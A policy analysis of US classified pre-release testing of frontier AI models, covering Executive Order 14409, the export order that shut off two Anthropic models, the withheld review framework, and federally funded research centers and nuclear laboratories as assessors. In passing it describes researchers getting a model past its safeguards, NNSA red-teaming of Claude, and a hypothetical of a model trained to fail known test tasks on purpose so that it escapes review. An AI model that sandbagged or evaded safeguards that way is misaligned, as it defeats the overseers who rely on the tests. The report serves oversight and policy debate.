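President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI also has a classified annex, but most of its instructions on testing are in the public text. Biden made the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, the main government contact for developers willing to have their models tested. He told the NSA to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks, and he gave the Energy Department a similar task for nuclear and radiological risks. The public text says briefly that the annex covers further sensitive matters, including countering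 adversaries' use of AI, and nothing in it suggests that the annex contains test questions or a passing score.

A presidential memorandum binds federal agencies, because the President may instruct them, but it does not bind companies. An annex to the memorandum presumably has the same force. Congress does not vote on the annex, and the President can rewrite it without telling the public. Members of Congress cannot count on reading it either. The White House withheld Trump's 2018 directive on offensive cyber operations from Congress until 2020, after Congress had passed legislation demanding access. An annex to a statute is therefore the safer kind of secret law, because people outside the executive branch have at least read it.

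### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention an annex. Section 3 gives the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a way to test advanced models before release. The Commerce Department, which oversees the testing center, has only a consulting role.

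Their first task is to build "a classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's cyber capabilities. The order does not extend the process to biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn how its model performed but has no right to the results. The order does not commit officials to sharing the threshold.

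The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Read literally, the loosely drafted provision lets the director set the threshold, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director decides whether each model crosses that threshold. Either way, the head of an intelligence agency makes the decision, and the order provides no appeal.

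A developer may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order places this period before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The Brennan Center also notes that it is unclear what happens if the testers need longer than 30 days or disagree with the developer about a fix.

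The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. This makes sense, because a bank or power company can use a strong model to find its own software flaws before attackers do. But early access is also commercially valuable, and the order contains no criteria for choosing who gets it.

Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorizes, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, including export controls. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it to hold the government to the 30-day limit.

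A classified process keeps producing new secrets, unlike a classified annex, whose text is fixed and which a committee or court can ask to see. Trump told the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, so they can repeatedly change the tasks and move the threshold, and outsiders may never find out.

### The export controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models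 for everyone that evening.

The public learned of the order from Anthropic, which said it cited "national security authorities". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, however, that the government had not disclosed the order.

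The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same tasks and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government did not disclose a specific threat. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

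An outsider could not tell who was right. Finding out would require an ordinary evaluation that gave the same tasks to Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, and to its competitors, to see whether Fable 5 did much better. The government published neither the comparative scores nor the method of defeating the safeguards, though it could have released the scores and withheld only the method, which was the part that might help an attacker.

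On June 26 Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organizations, according to Stratfor, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Because the two sides negotiated these terms in private, other developers have little way of knowing what would trigger such an order or what they would have to promise to get it lifted.

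This secrecy came from an unpublished letter, not from the order's new benchmark, which the agencies had hardly begun to build. Publishing the benchmark would not prevent a repeat, because Commerce could use the same export powers without it.

Since nobody outside could check the evidence, people looked for motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reported questions about whether that dispute lay behind the export controls, and reported that allies of the administration denied it. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled against the Pentagon, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley,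 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling concerned the Pentagon's label and not Commerce's June order, so it does not show that the order was unjustified. But a judge did reject one official security claim against the company after examining it, and the evidence for the June order has had no such public examination.

On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and it said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. By July 8 it had the government's approval for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that a company that has just seen a rival lose its products will treat a request as an order. This is a plausible inference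 about OpenAI's motives. If it is correct, the government can have most of the effect of a license without claiming the power to issue one.

### The framework that the White House withheld

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a group of invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that officials planned to give the details only to participants.

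Some of the contents leaked at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which makes the test more realistic but leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

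If the leak is accurate, the framework also narrows Trump's order. The order bases coverage on cyber capability and does not distinguish between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. The leaked definition excludes open models. A government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, which is a practical reason for the exclusion but would be a better reason to test open models before release.

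The invited companies can plan around these rules, but smaller developers, allied governments and independent researchers know only what sources told reporters. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and could not tell whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British AI Security Institute would want to know, because it tests American models before release.

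### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy had asked for the framework on August 7. When it sued on September 1, it also sought a preliminary injunction, as Allen's case page shows. Two weeks later, it received 132 heavily redacted pages. According to Marcus, they showed very little beyond the fact that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions.

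Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies to join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. In October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld every record it had found.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index of the withheld records dates the framework July 31, but the messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared begin on June 25. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government cited only one record for its legal authority, a draft executive order from May 24, and withheld it as privileged. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

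The national security claim seems inconsistent with what the White House said in August, because the exemption covers only properly classified records. Asked about the framework then, an official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow under extra conditions. According to the October letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage", a phrase that falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret.

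The government also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Seven pages of rules written by officials seem unlikely to consist entirely of such material.

By early December the framework remained unpublished, and no ruling on the exemptions had come to light.

### The case for a classified test

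There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Developers can train models on the same kind of scored tasks as those in a benchmark. If the NSA published a good set of automatically graded hacking tasks, a foreign laboratory could use it to train a model that is better at hacking. Hickok, who criticizes the order, grants that secrecy also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

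A published test would also be easy to cheat. Suppose a model becomes covered if it completes 30 of 50 known tasks. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail 21 of them and leave its other hacking skills intact. This would be much harder if the developer didn't know the tasks.

The other argument is that the NSA can write tests that civilian evaluators cannot. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends the government's own, so it knows about unpublished software flaws and the methods foreign intelligence services use. A model that finds a flaw that was never in its training data has shown real skill, because it cannot have memorized the answer. The NSA could not give civilian evaluators this test without revealing the flaw. NSA staff can also recognize when a model has reinvented a technique that a hostile service already uses, which civilian evaluators might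 miss.

These arguments don't depend on trusting one administration. Biden assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA in 2024, and Trump expanded that role. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises Trump's order for creating a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and argues that this is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order on AI.

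Still, the NSA's advantage is easy to overstate. The British institute learned a great deal about OpenAI's models from its Zero Energy test and could publish the results, including its own setup error. If the NSA made a similar mistake, only the cleared people who read the report could notice it.

Secrecy also creates security problems. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Hospitals and power companies can also make little use of the results if the people who defend their networks cannot read them.

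### What the critics object to

Most critics of the classified process do not ask the NSA to publish its test questions. The libertarian Cato Institute accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it objects to hiding the definition of a covered model, the criteria for evaluating one, and the reasons for each outcome. The institute argues that an evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on the developer's claims, and that it does not build trust if nobody can check it. People may suspect the government of favoring a developer whose model it approves or holding a grudge against one whose model it blocks.

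In June, Cato analyst Juan Londoño called the order "a step in the right direction", according to PBS, although he already worried about how the NSA director would choose models. The weak point in Cato's position is that "criteria" is ambiguous. It could mean the kinds of capability that trigger a review, which officials could publish at little risk, or the detailed scoring rubric, which would help a developer who wants to train a model to fail.

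Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, complained that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". People could judge relevance from a good description of what the tests cover, but they would need to see the tasks and the grading to judge quality, so she is objecting to secret test items as well as secret rules. Cleared reviewers could check quality on the public's behalf, but that would not be the public scrutiny Ibrahim wants. She also objects that outsiders cannot see who helped shape the framework.

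In a June analysis, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions who will do the testing, who will have the final say and who else might influence the decision. It notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff, and that David Sacks reportedly helped to delay the order after leaving his post as White House AI adviser. These concerns would matter just as much if the NSA published every test question. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is in charge.

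| Critic | Secret test items | Secret criteria | Secret or unclear procedures | Lack of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | Accepts, for details that help attackers | Objects | Objects | Does not raise it |
| AI Now Institute | Objects | Objects | Objects | Does not raise it |
| Brennan Center | Does not raise it | Wants Congress to set standards | Objects | Asks who has the final say |
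| Hickok | Grants the security purpose | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Atlantic Council | Accepts, for some technical details | Objects | Objects | Objects |

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The arguments for secrecy apply to the tasks, the answers and the exact cutoff. They don't justify hiding how long a review may last, who conducts it or how a developer can contest the result, because a foreign hacker gains nothing from knowing the deadline for an appeal.

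The criteria are the difficult part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers export controls on encryption as a precedent. For decades the government published the key lengths at which its rules applied but kept its methods of assessment classified. A company knows the key length in its own design, but it cannot know whether its AI model will pass a secret hacking test. The nearest AI equivalent to key length is the amount of computing used in training. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set the line at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy admits that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since better algorithms and cheap later training can make a small model dangerous. She would use a public number only to tell developers that a review is coming, and use classified tests to judge the danger. This would give developers most of the warning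 they need while revealing very little to attackers.

She also proposes that the government release a model by default when time runs out, unless it invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons in writing. Each year it would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would not reveal any test questions, and they would have shown by now whether the government was keeping to the 30-day limit.

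The Atlantic Council proposes stricter rules for emergencies. Before suspending a model already in public use, officials would have to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm. They would send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted only 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because members of Congress would have seen the government's evidence by about June 14 and Anthropic would have had something definite to dispute.

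The people who hear an appeal against a classified result must have clearances and enough technical skill to tell a good test from a bad one, and they should not work for the NSA. Few people meet all these conditions, which is one reason some proposals would add outside assessors to the process.

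## Could federally funded research centers serve as independent assessors?

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are the obvious candidates to check a classified test from outside. Many have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they do not sell AI models. But they depend on government agencies for money and assignments, so they can more easily be independent of developers than of the officials whose tests they would check.

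These centers date from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly and found its own hiring rules too rigid. It paid contractors to run laboratories such as Oak Ridge, which supported the atomic bomb project. Congressional Research Service analyst Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* that contractors are still exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring.

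### What the regulation requires

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how federal agencies buy goods and services, sets the terms for these centers in section 35.017. An agency may sponsor a center only to meet a special long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The center gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government staff and facilities, and to sensitive or proprietary data from the government and its suppliers. One center could therefore hold the NSA's secret test questions and a developer's trade secrets at the same time. However, the center could not demand a model, so a developer would still have to lend it voluntarily, as with CAISSI.

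In exchange, the center must work objectively and independently in the public interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It must also be free from organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when a contractor's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. A firm that sold security services to OpenAI would have such a conflict if it also graded OpenAI's models. The center may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and it may not bid against them for any federal work except a contract to run such a center.

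The ban on bidding need not cover the center's parent organization. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a Defense Department center called Lincoln Laboratory, and the rest of the university may compete for contracts. The regulation also lets each sponsor decide whether its center may take outside work, and lists for-profit companies among the possible customers. So a center's legal status alone does not prevent it from taking money from AI developers; its agreement with its sponsor determines whether it can.

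A sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, and the head of the agency can renew it for up to five more after a review. The reviewers ask whether the agency still needs the center, whether anyone else could do the work, and how well the center has met the agency's needs while staying objective. This arrangement works well enough when a center advises on radar, because the sponsor suffers if the radar fails and so wants honest advice, but less well when the center's job is to find mistakes that would embarrass the sponsor.

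Sponsors rarely dismiss a center's operator, though. Gallo notes that RAND has run the Air Force's center since 1946, and that one Energy Department laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. In 2009 the Energy Department estimated that a competition to replace an operator would take about 18 months of staff time and cost $3 million to $5 million per bidder. A center is therefore unlikely to lose its contract over unwelcome findings, but its sponsor may give the next interesting assignment to someone else.

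The government is rewriting the whole regulation. *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025) announced an interim version of Part 35 in July 2025, and *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that formal rulemaking on the first 20 parts began in June 2026. The interim text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps all the duties described above in plainer language.

### Forty-one centers of three types

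As of February 2026, 12 federal agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 centers. According to Gallo, the government funded over $31 billion of research at them in fiscal 2024. That was 17% of all federally funded research, up from 5% in fiscal 1953. The Energy Department sponsors 16 of the centers, including the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department sponsors 10.

The government sorts the centers by the kind of work they do:

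| Type | Number | Main work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | 26 | Develops and prototypes new technology | Lincoln Laboratory |
| Study and analysis center | 10 | Advises on policy and strategy | RAND's Project Air Force |
| Systems engineering and integration center | 5 | Helps specify complex systems and tests whether they work | MITRE's National Security Engineering Center |

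A laboratory or systems engineering center is the natural place to run an AI evaluation, because the work needs engineers, computers and people who know how to attack a network. A study and analysis center would be more useful for reviewing the method afterwards or advising officials on how to respond to the result.

The Defense Department also sponsors 15 university affiliated research centers, which resemble FFRDCs but must belong to a university and have education as part of their mission. They have more freedom to compete for public and private contracts, and the Pentagon supervises them less closely. The primary sponsor of a Defense Department FFRDC must approve all its work before it goes on contract, whereas each military service or agency that sponsors a university center oversees its own contracts and policy. A university center could therefore more easily accept an assignment its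 sponsor did not choose, but it could also more easily accept money from a developer.

### The proposal to use four Defense Department centers

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy memo by Mingyan Liu, was published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026. It proposes that the Defense Department designate existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors in the process under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The memo also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

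Liu names four suitable centers: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have done AI and cybersecurity work and already have contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable.

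The British AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test took months to build but only days to run, so a center with its tools ready could probably repeat a cyber test well within the 30 days the executive order allows. Most of the effort would go into building an independent test beforehand, and a center that only reran the NSA's benchmark would miss any flaws in it.

The memo is somewhat unclear about which of these the centers would do. Its summary first calls them assessors of "evaluation standards", which suggests they would check the NSA's benchmark, but later refers to the developers whose models they would assess. Checking the benchmark is the better answer to Liu's complaint, because a bad benchmark gives bad results no matter who runs it. Testing individual models would better guard against carelessness or favoritism in a particular case.

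Liu models the division of work on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. In FedRAMP's traditional procedure, the cloud company hires an accredited outside assessor to test its security, and a government official reads the results and decides whether to accept the risk. Under Liu's proposal, the FFRDCs would likewise do the assessments, and cleared federal agencies would make the final authorization decision.

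The proposal improves on FedRAMP in one respect, because the developer would not choose or pay the assessor. This matters to the Federation, which complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. ("Entirely" is too strong, since the American and British government institutes also test models.)

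The comparison with FedRAMP also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because FedRAMP assessors work from published security requirements. A cloud company that fails can see which requirements it missed and dispute the finding. An AI developer assessed against a classified benchmark could do this only if officials chose to share the details. The agencies could also overrule the assessor in secret. For the second opinion to count, they would at least have to record when they disagreed with the assessor and why.

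### How independent are the four centers?

Liu argues that because sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, the centers do not rely on developers' money and have no stake in whether a model is covered. They probably do not rely on developers' money, but it does not follow that they have no stake, because a center can also have an interest in pleasing its sponsor.

The appendix to Gallo's report lists the sponsor of all four centers only as the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. Two more detailed lists, the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* and the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*, identify the office responsible for each center.

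| Center | Operator | Primary sponsor | Federally funded research, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | $1,431.7 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | $1,360.6 million |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | $147.4 million |
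| Center for Communications and Computing | IDA | National Security Agency | $85.2 million |

The IDA center is a poor choice. Its primary sponsor is the NSA, according to the National Science Foundation's master list, so the NSA would be paying for the check on its own work. The agency would also approve the assignment and help judge the center's performance at renewal. The center's mathematicians and computer scientists may be the best people to help the NSA build its benchmark, but for the same reason they should not validate it.

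The other three centers are more plausible assessors. The under secretary who sponsors them is outside the NSA and did not design the benchmark, so their staff could report a flaw in it without criticizing their own sponsor's work. But the under secretary and the NSA director both answer to the Secretary of Defense. Liu also counts the centers' working relationships with the agencies building the benchmark as an advantage. Those relationships would help the assessors understand the NSA's methods quickly, but they also mean that an assessor may be criticizing a customer.

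How much this matters depends on the assessor's purpose. If the aim is to catch technical errors, such as the setup error in the Zero Energy test, a competent second team is valuable even when it has the same boss as the first. Most such errors are honest mistakes, and the NSA would want to know about them.

The three centers would help much less in persuading outsiders that the government is treating developers fairly. After its court fight with the Pentagon over the supply chain label, Anthropic would have reason to doubt an assessor funded by the same department, however careful its staff were.

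Using a different department's center would not necessarily solve the problem. Gallo's list shows that the NSA's partners in the benchmarking work, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency), also have systems engineering centers, so each of the three could end up hiring its own center as its assessor. MITRE runs the Treasury and Homeland Security centers, as well as the only center that NIST sponsors.

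MITRE operates six of the 41 centers. Those six accounted for about $2.4 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024, and the Defense Department center alone made up about 60% of that. This gives MITRE a financial reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon even when its staff are working for NIST, although it isn't evidence that they would bias a finding. Officials choosing an assessor should therefore look at the operator's whole business as well as the sponsor.

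The sponsor's power to approve work is easier to deal with. If the under secretary had to approve each assessment, the Pentagon could avoid an awkward one by never commissioning it. The department could instead approve a standing assignment covering every model the NSA tests and let the center decide what to examine. It could also let the center send its findings to all the agencies involved in the decision, so that no single office could suppress them.

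### The National AI Laboratory proposal

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC to study how AI models behave, develop ways to measure them and test them for security risks. The laboratory would also support technical standards, export controls and the promotion of American AI abroad.

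The main argument for using a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is that it could make hiring easier. According to the proposal, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that covers most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could pay more than the civil service, though probably still less than the companies. It could also offer researchers the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results, which many industry jobs do not.

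The plan has two versions, a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of staff and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars per year", about the scale of the cybersecurity center that NIST already sponsors. The proposal compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year, but gives no budget for the laboratory itself. Either version would be much larger than CAISSI, and the full laboratory's running costs would be towards the upper end of the range in the plan for an enlarged CAISSI.

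Neither version would have to train a frontier model from scratch, because the staff could experiment on models that companies had already trained. According to the proposal, computing would still cost millions of dollars a year.

Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. Commerce published its first notice for the existing NIST center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later, in September 2014. If Commerce announced the new laboratory now, it could expect the laboratory to open around the middle of 2028. That is a long wait in a field where OpenAI's models went from failing the Zero Energy test to passing it within a few months.

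The regulation also requires Commerce to show, before creating a center, that no existing source can meet the need effectively. The Federation argues that existing centers do not meet this need, citing the Software Engineering Institute, whose AI work focuses on defense rather than the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. But Liu's memo recommends the same institute as an assessor of frontier models. If the Pentagon took that advice, an opponent of the new laboratory could point to the institute as an existing source.

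The two proposals can be reconciled because Liu's assessors would work on a classified cyber benchmark, while the new laboratory would mostly do open research on a much wider range of questions. Commerce would have to state that division clearly in the laboratory's mission statement. The Federation acknowledges that Commerce would also have to distinguish the laboratory from NIST's existing cybersecurity center.

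Commerce must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes CAISSI for this role. At current budgets, CAISSI, a $10 million office, would supervise a laboratory up to 13 times its size, so it would need to grow even if the laboratory took over much of its testing.

The laboratory has a more basic weakness as a home for restricted results, because its mission would include promoting American AI exports, and a report that an American model is dangerous could hurt those exports. Commerce, which would sponsor the laboratory, also issued the June order that made Anthropic shut off two models, so the laboratory might one day have to assess the evidence for its sponsor's own decision. The Federation says the laboratory would be independent of commercial interests. That is true of its ownership, but its export mission would make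 it less than fully independent.

The laboratory would do better work on methods. According to the proposal, much of its research would need no access to classified information, although some staff might need clearances to test whether a model could leak specific secrets. A public laboratory with well-paid researchers could develop tests that the NSA and others then adapt for classified use. Outside scientists could find flaws in those tests before they became classified.

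### Limits on creating and using centers

The Pentagon could not readily create its own version of the laboratory. Congress has banned new Defense Department centers in every annual defense appropriations bill since 1993, Gallo reports. A separate permanent law covers any center that did not exist before June 2, 1986. It requires the Defense and Homeland Security departments and NASA to report to Congress on the center's purpose and then wait 60 days before using defense appropriations for it. All four centers Liu names are exempt because the youngest, the Software Engineering Institute, dates from 1984. Neither restriction stops Commerce from sponsoring a new center with its own money.

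The existing centers also have limited staff time. Congress caps the total time that Defense Department centers may spend on the department's work each year, and the department divides the allowance among them. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for a 2018 report that demand far exceeded the cap and that they had to defer some work to later years. Unless Congress raised the cap, AI assessments would displace other projects, and a deferred assessment would be useless to a developer waiting to release a model.

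The cap on hours does not apply when a Defense Department center works for another agency, so it may be better for the Treasury or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to commission and pay for the assessments Liu proposes. The NSA would then no longer be the customer. The center's primary sponsor would still have to permit the work, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows it only when private firms cannot supply the same service. The need for cleared staff and access to the benchmark would help meet that condition.

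Private contractors might disagree, since they have long complained of "mission creep", in which a center expands beyond its original purpose into work that companies could do. Their trade association, the Professional Services Council, argues that private firms are now at least as good as the centers at systems engineering. In a 2016 report that Gallo quotes, the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, agreed that companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from the centers. But it saw sound reasons to keep using the centers in many cases, including concerns about conflicts of interest and access to confidential competitive information.

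Google would hesitate to show an unreleased model to a contractor that also worked for OpenAI, and a contractor hoping to sell to either company would have a reason to evaluate that company's models leniently. A federally funded research center that cannot sell to developers avoids both problems, provided that its sponsoring agreement rules out such work.

To prevent mission creep, the regulation requires every assignment to fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. Testing a model's hacking ability fits a center that already works on cybersecurity, but testing its knowledge of pathogens would not. The four centers therefore could not simply take on biology and chemistry if a later President extended the order to those subjects. Congress or the sponsors would have to find another assessor, perhaps the biodefense center that the Department of Homeland Security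 sponsors.

Officials would want to know how good these centers' work is before relying on any of them, but little evidence is available. In 2022, GAO found that the under secretary's office, which manages the Defense Department's overall FFRDC program, had no yearly access to information on the centers' performance and effectiveness. GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to supply it. In May 2026, Gallo still listed such a requirement as something Congress could impose.

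The office presumably knows more about the three candidate centers it sponsors. The gap is more serious for the IDA center, because the NSA is best placed to know how well the center performs. If the Pentagon proposed that center as a check on the NSA, it would be relying largely on the NSA's opinion of the center.

GAO found similar problems at the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The department surveys the officials who use its centers, but the responsible office had not examined the risk of relying on incomplete survey data and had not fully analyzed the written comments. The process for coordinating projects could also miss some of them, which made it harder to spot duplicated work. Even complete surveys would measure mainly whether the customer was satisfied, and an agency may be most satisfied with an assessor that never finds anything wrong. (GAO's 2019 audit of conflict-of-interest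 rules gives no reassurance about the four centers either, because it covered only study and analysis centers.)

Before choosing an assessor, the Pentagon could give each candidate center a benchmark with several deliberate flaws, such as a wrong answer key or a network that gives the model too much access, and count how many the center finds. A center that missed most of them would be a poor check on the NSA, no matter who its sponsor was. The department could publish the number found without revealing anything about the real benchmark, which would give Congress better evidence than a customer survey.

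## What can the national laboratories do that other evaluators cannot?

A research center could find every planted flaw in a cyber benchmark and still be unable to grade a test about nuclear weapons. Most of the people who can grade one work at three national laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the nuclear explosives in American weapons, and Sandia, which engineers most of the other components. Contractors run all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the weapons stockpile.

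### Why a nuclear test needs weapons scientists

Suppose a model gives three different answers to a question about nuclear weapon design. A university physicist can rule out any answer that breaks the known laws of physics. If all three are physically possible, choosing between them requires data from past weapons tests, or computer codes that the laboratories have checked against those tests. This information is Restricted Data, which a physicist without an Energy Department clearance cannot see. OpenAI faced this limit in 2024, when it tested its o1 model using only unclassified nuclear questions. It acknowledged that it could not assess some steps in weapons development this way, and that a full evaluation would need the Energy Department's involvement.

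A grade may need to be as secret as the data behind it, because marking an answer correct confirms it. Even a total score can confirm an answer. If a laboratory reports that 31 of a model's 50 answers are right, then grades the set again with one answer changed and reports 32, the new answer must be correct. To avoid this, a laboratory can grade each set only once, or release only a rough finding, such as whether the model would give a beginner meaningful help.

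Livermore ran something close to an uplift test long before there were AI models. In the Nth Country Experiment, from 1964 to 1967, a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets tried to design a nuclear explosive from published sources. They produced a credible design, but the laboratory needed its own weapons designers to establish that it was credible.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The testing used red teaming, in which experts tried to get the model to help with nuclear weapons. NNSA then moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise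 was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

Anthropic did not disclose the findings. It said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests, but the public has never learned whether Claude gave the testers any useful information, how many questions they asked or how they graded the answers. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that NNSA gives it only high-level measures and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. A developer in that position may know that its model has a problem but not which answers revealed it.

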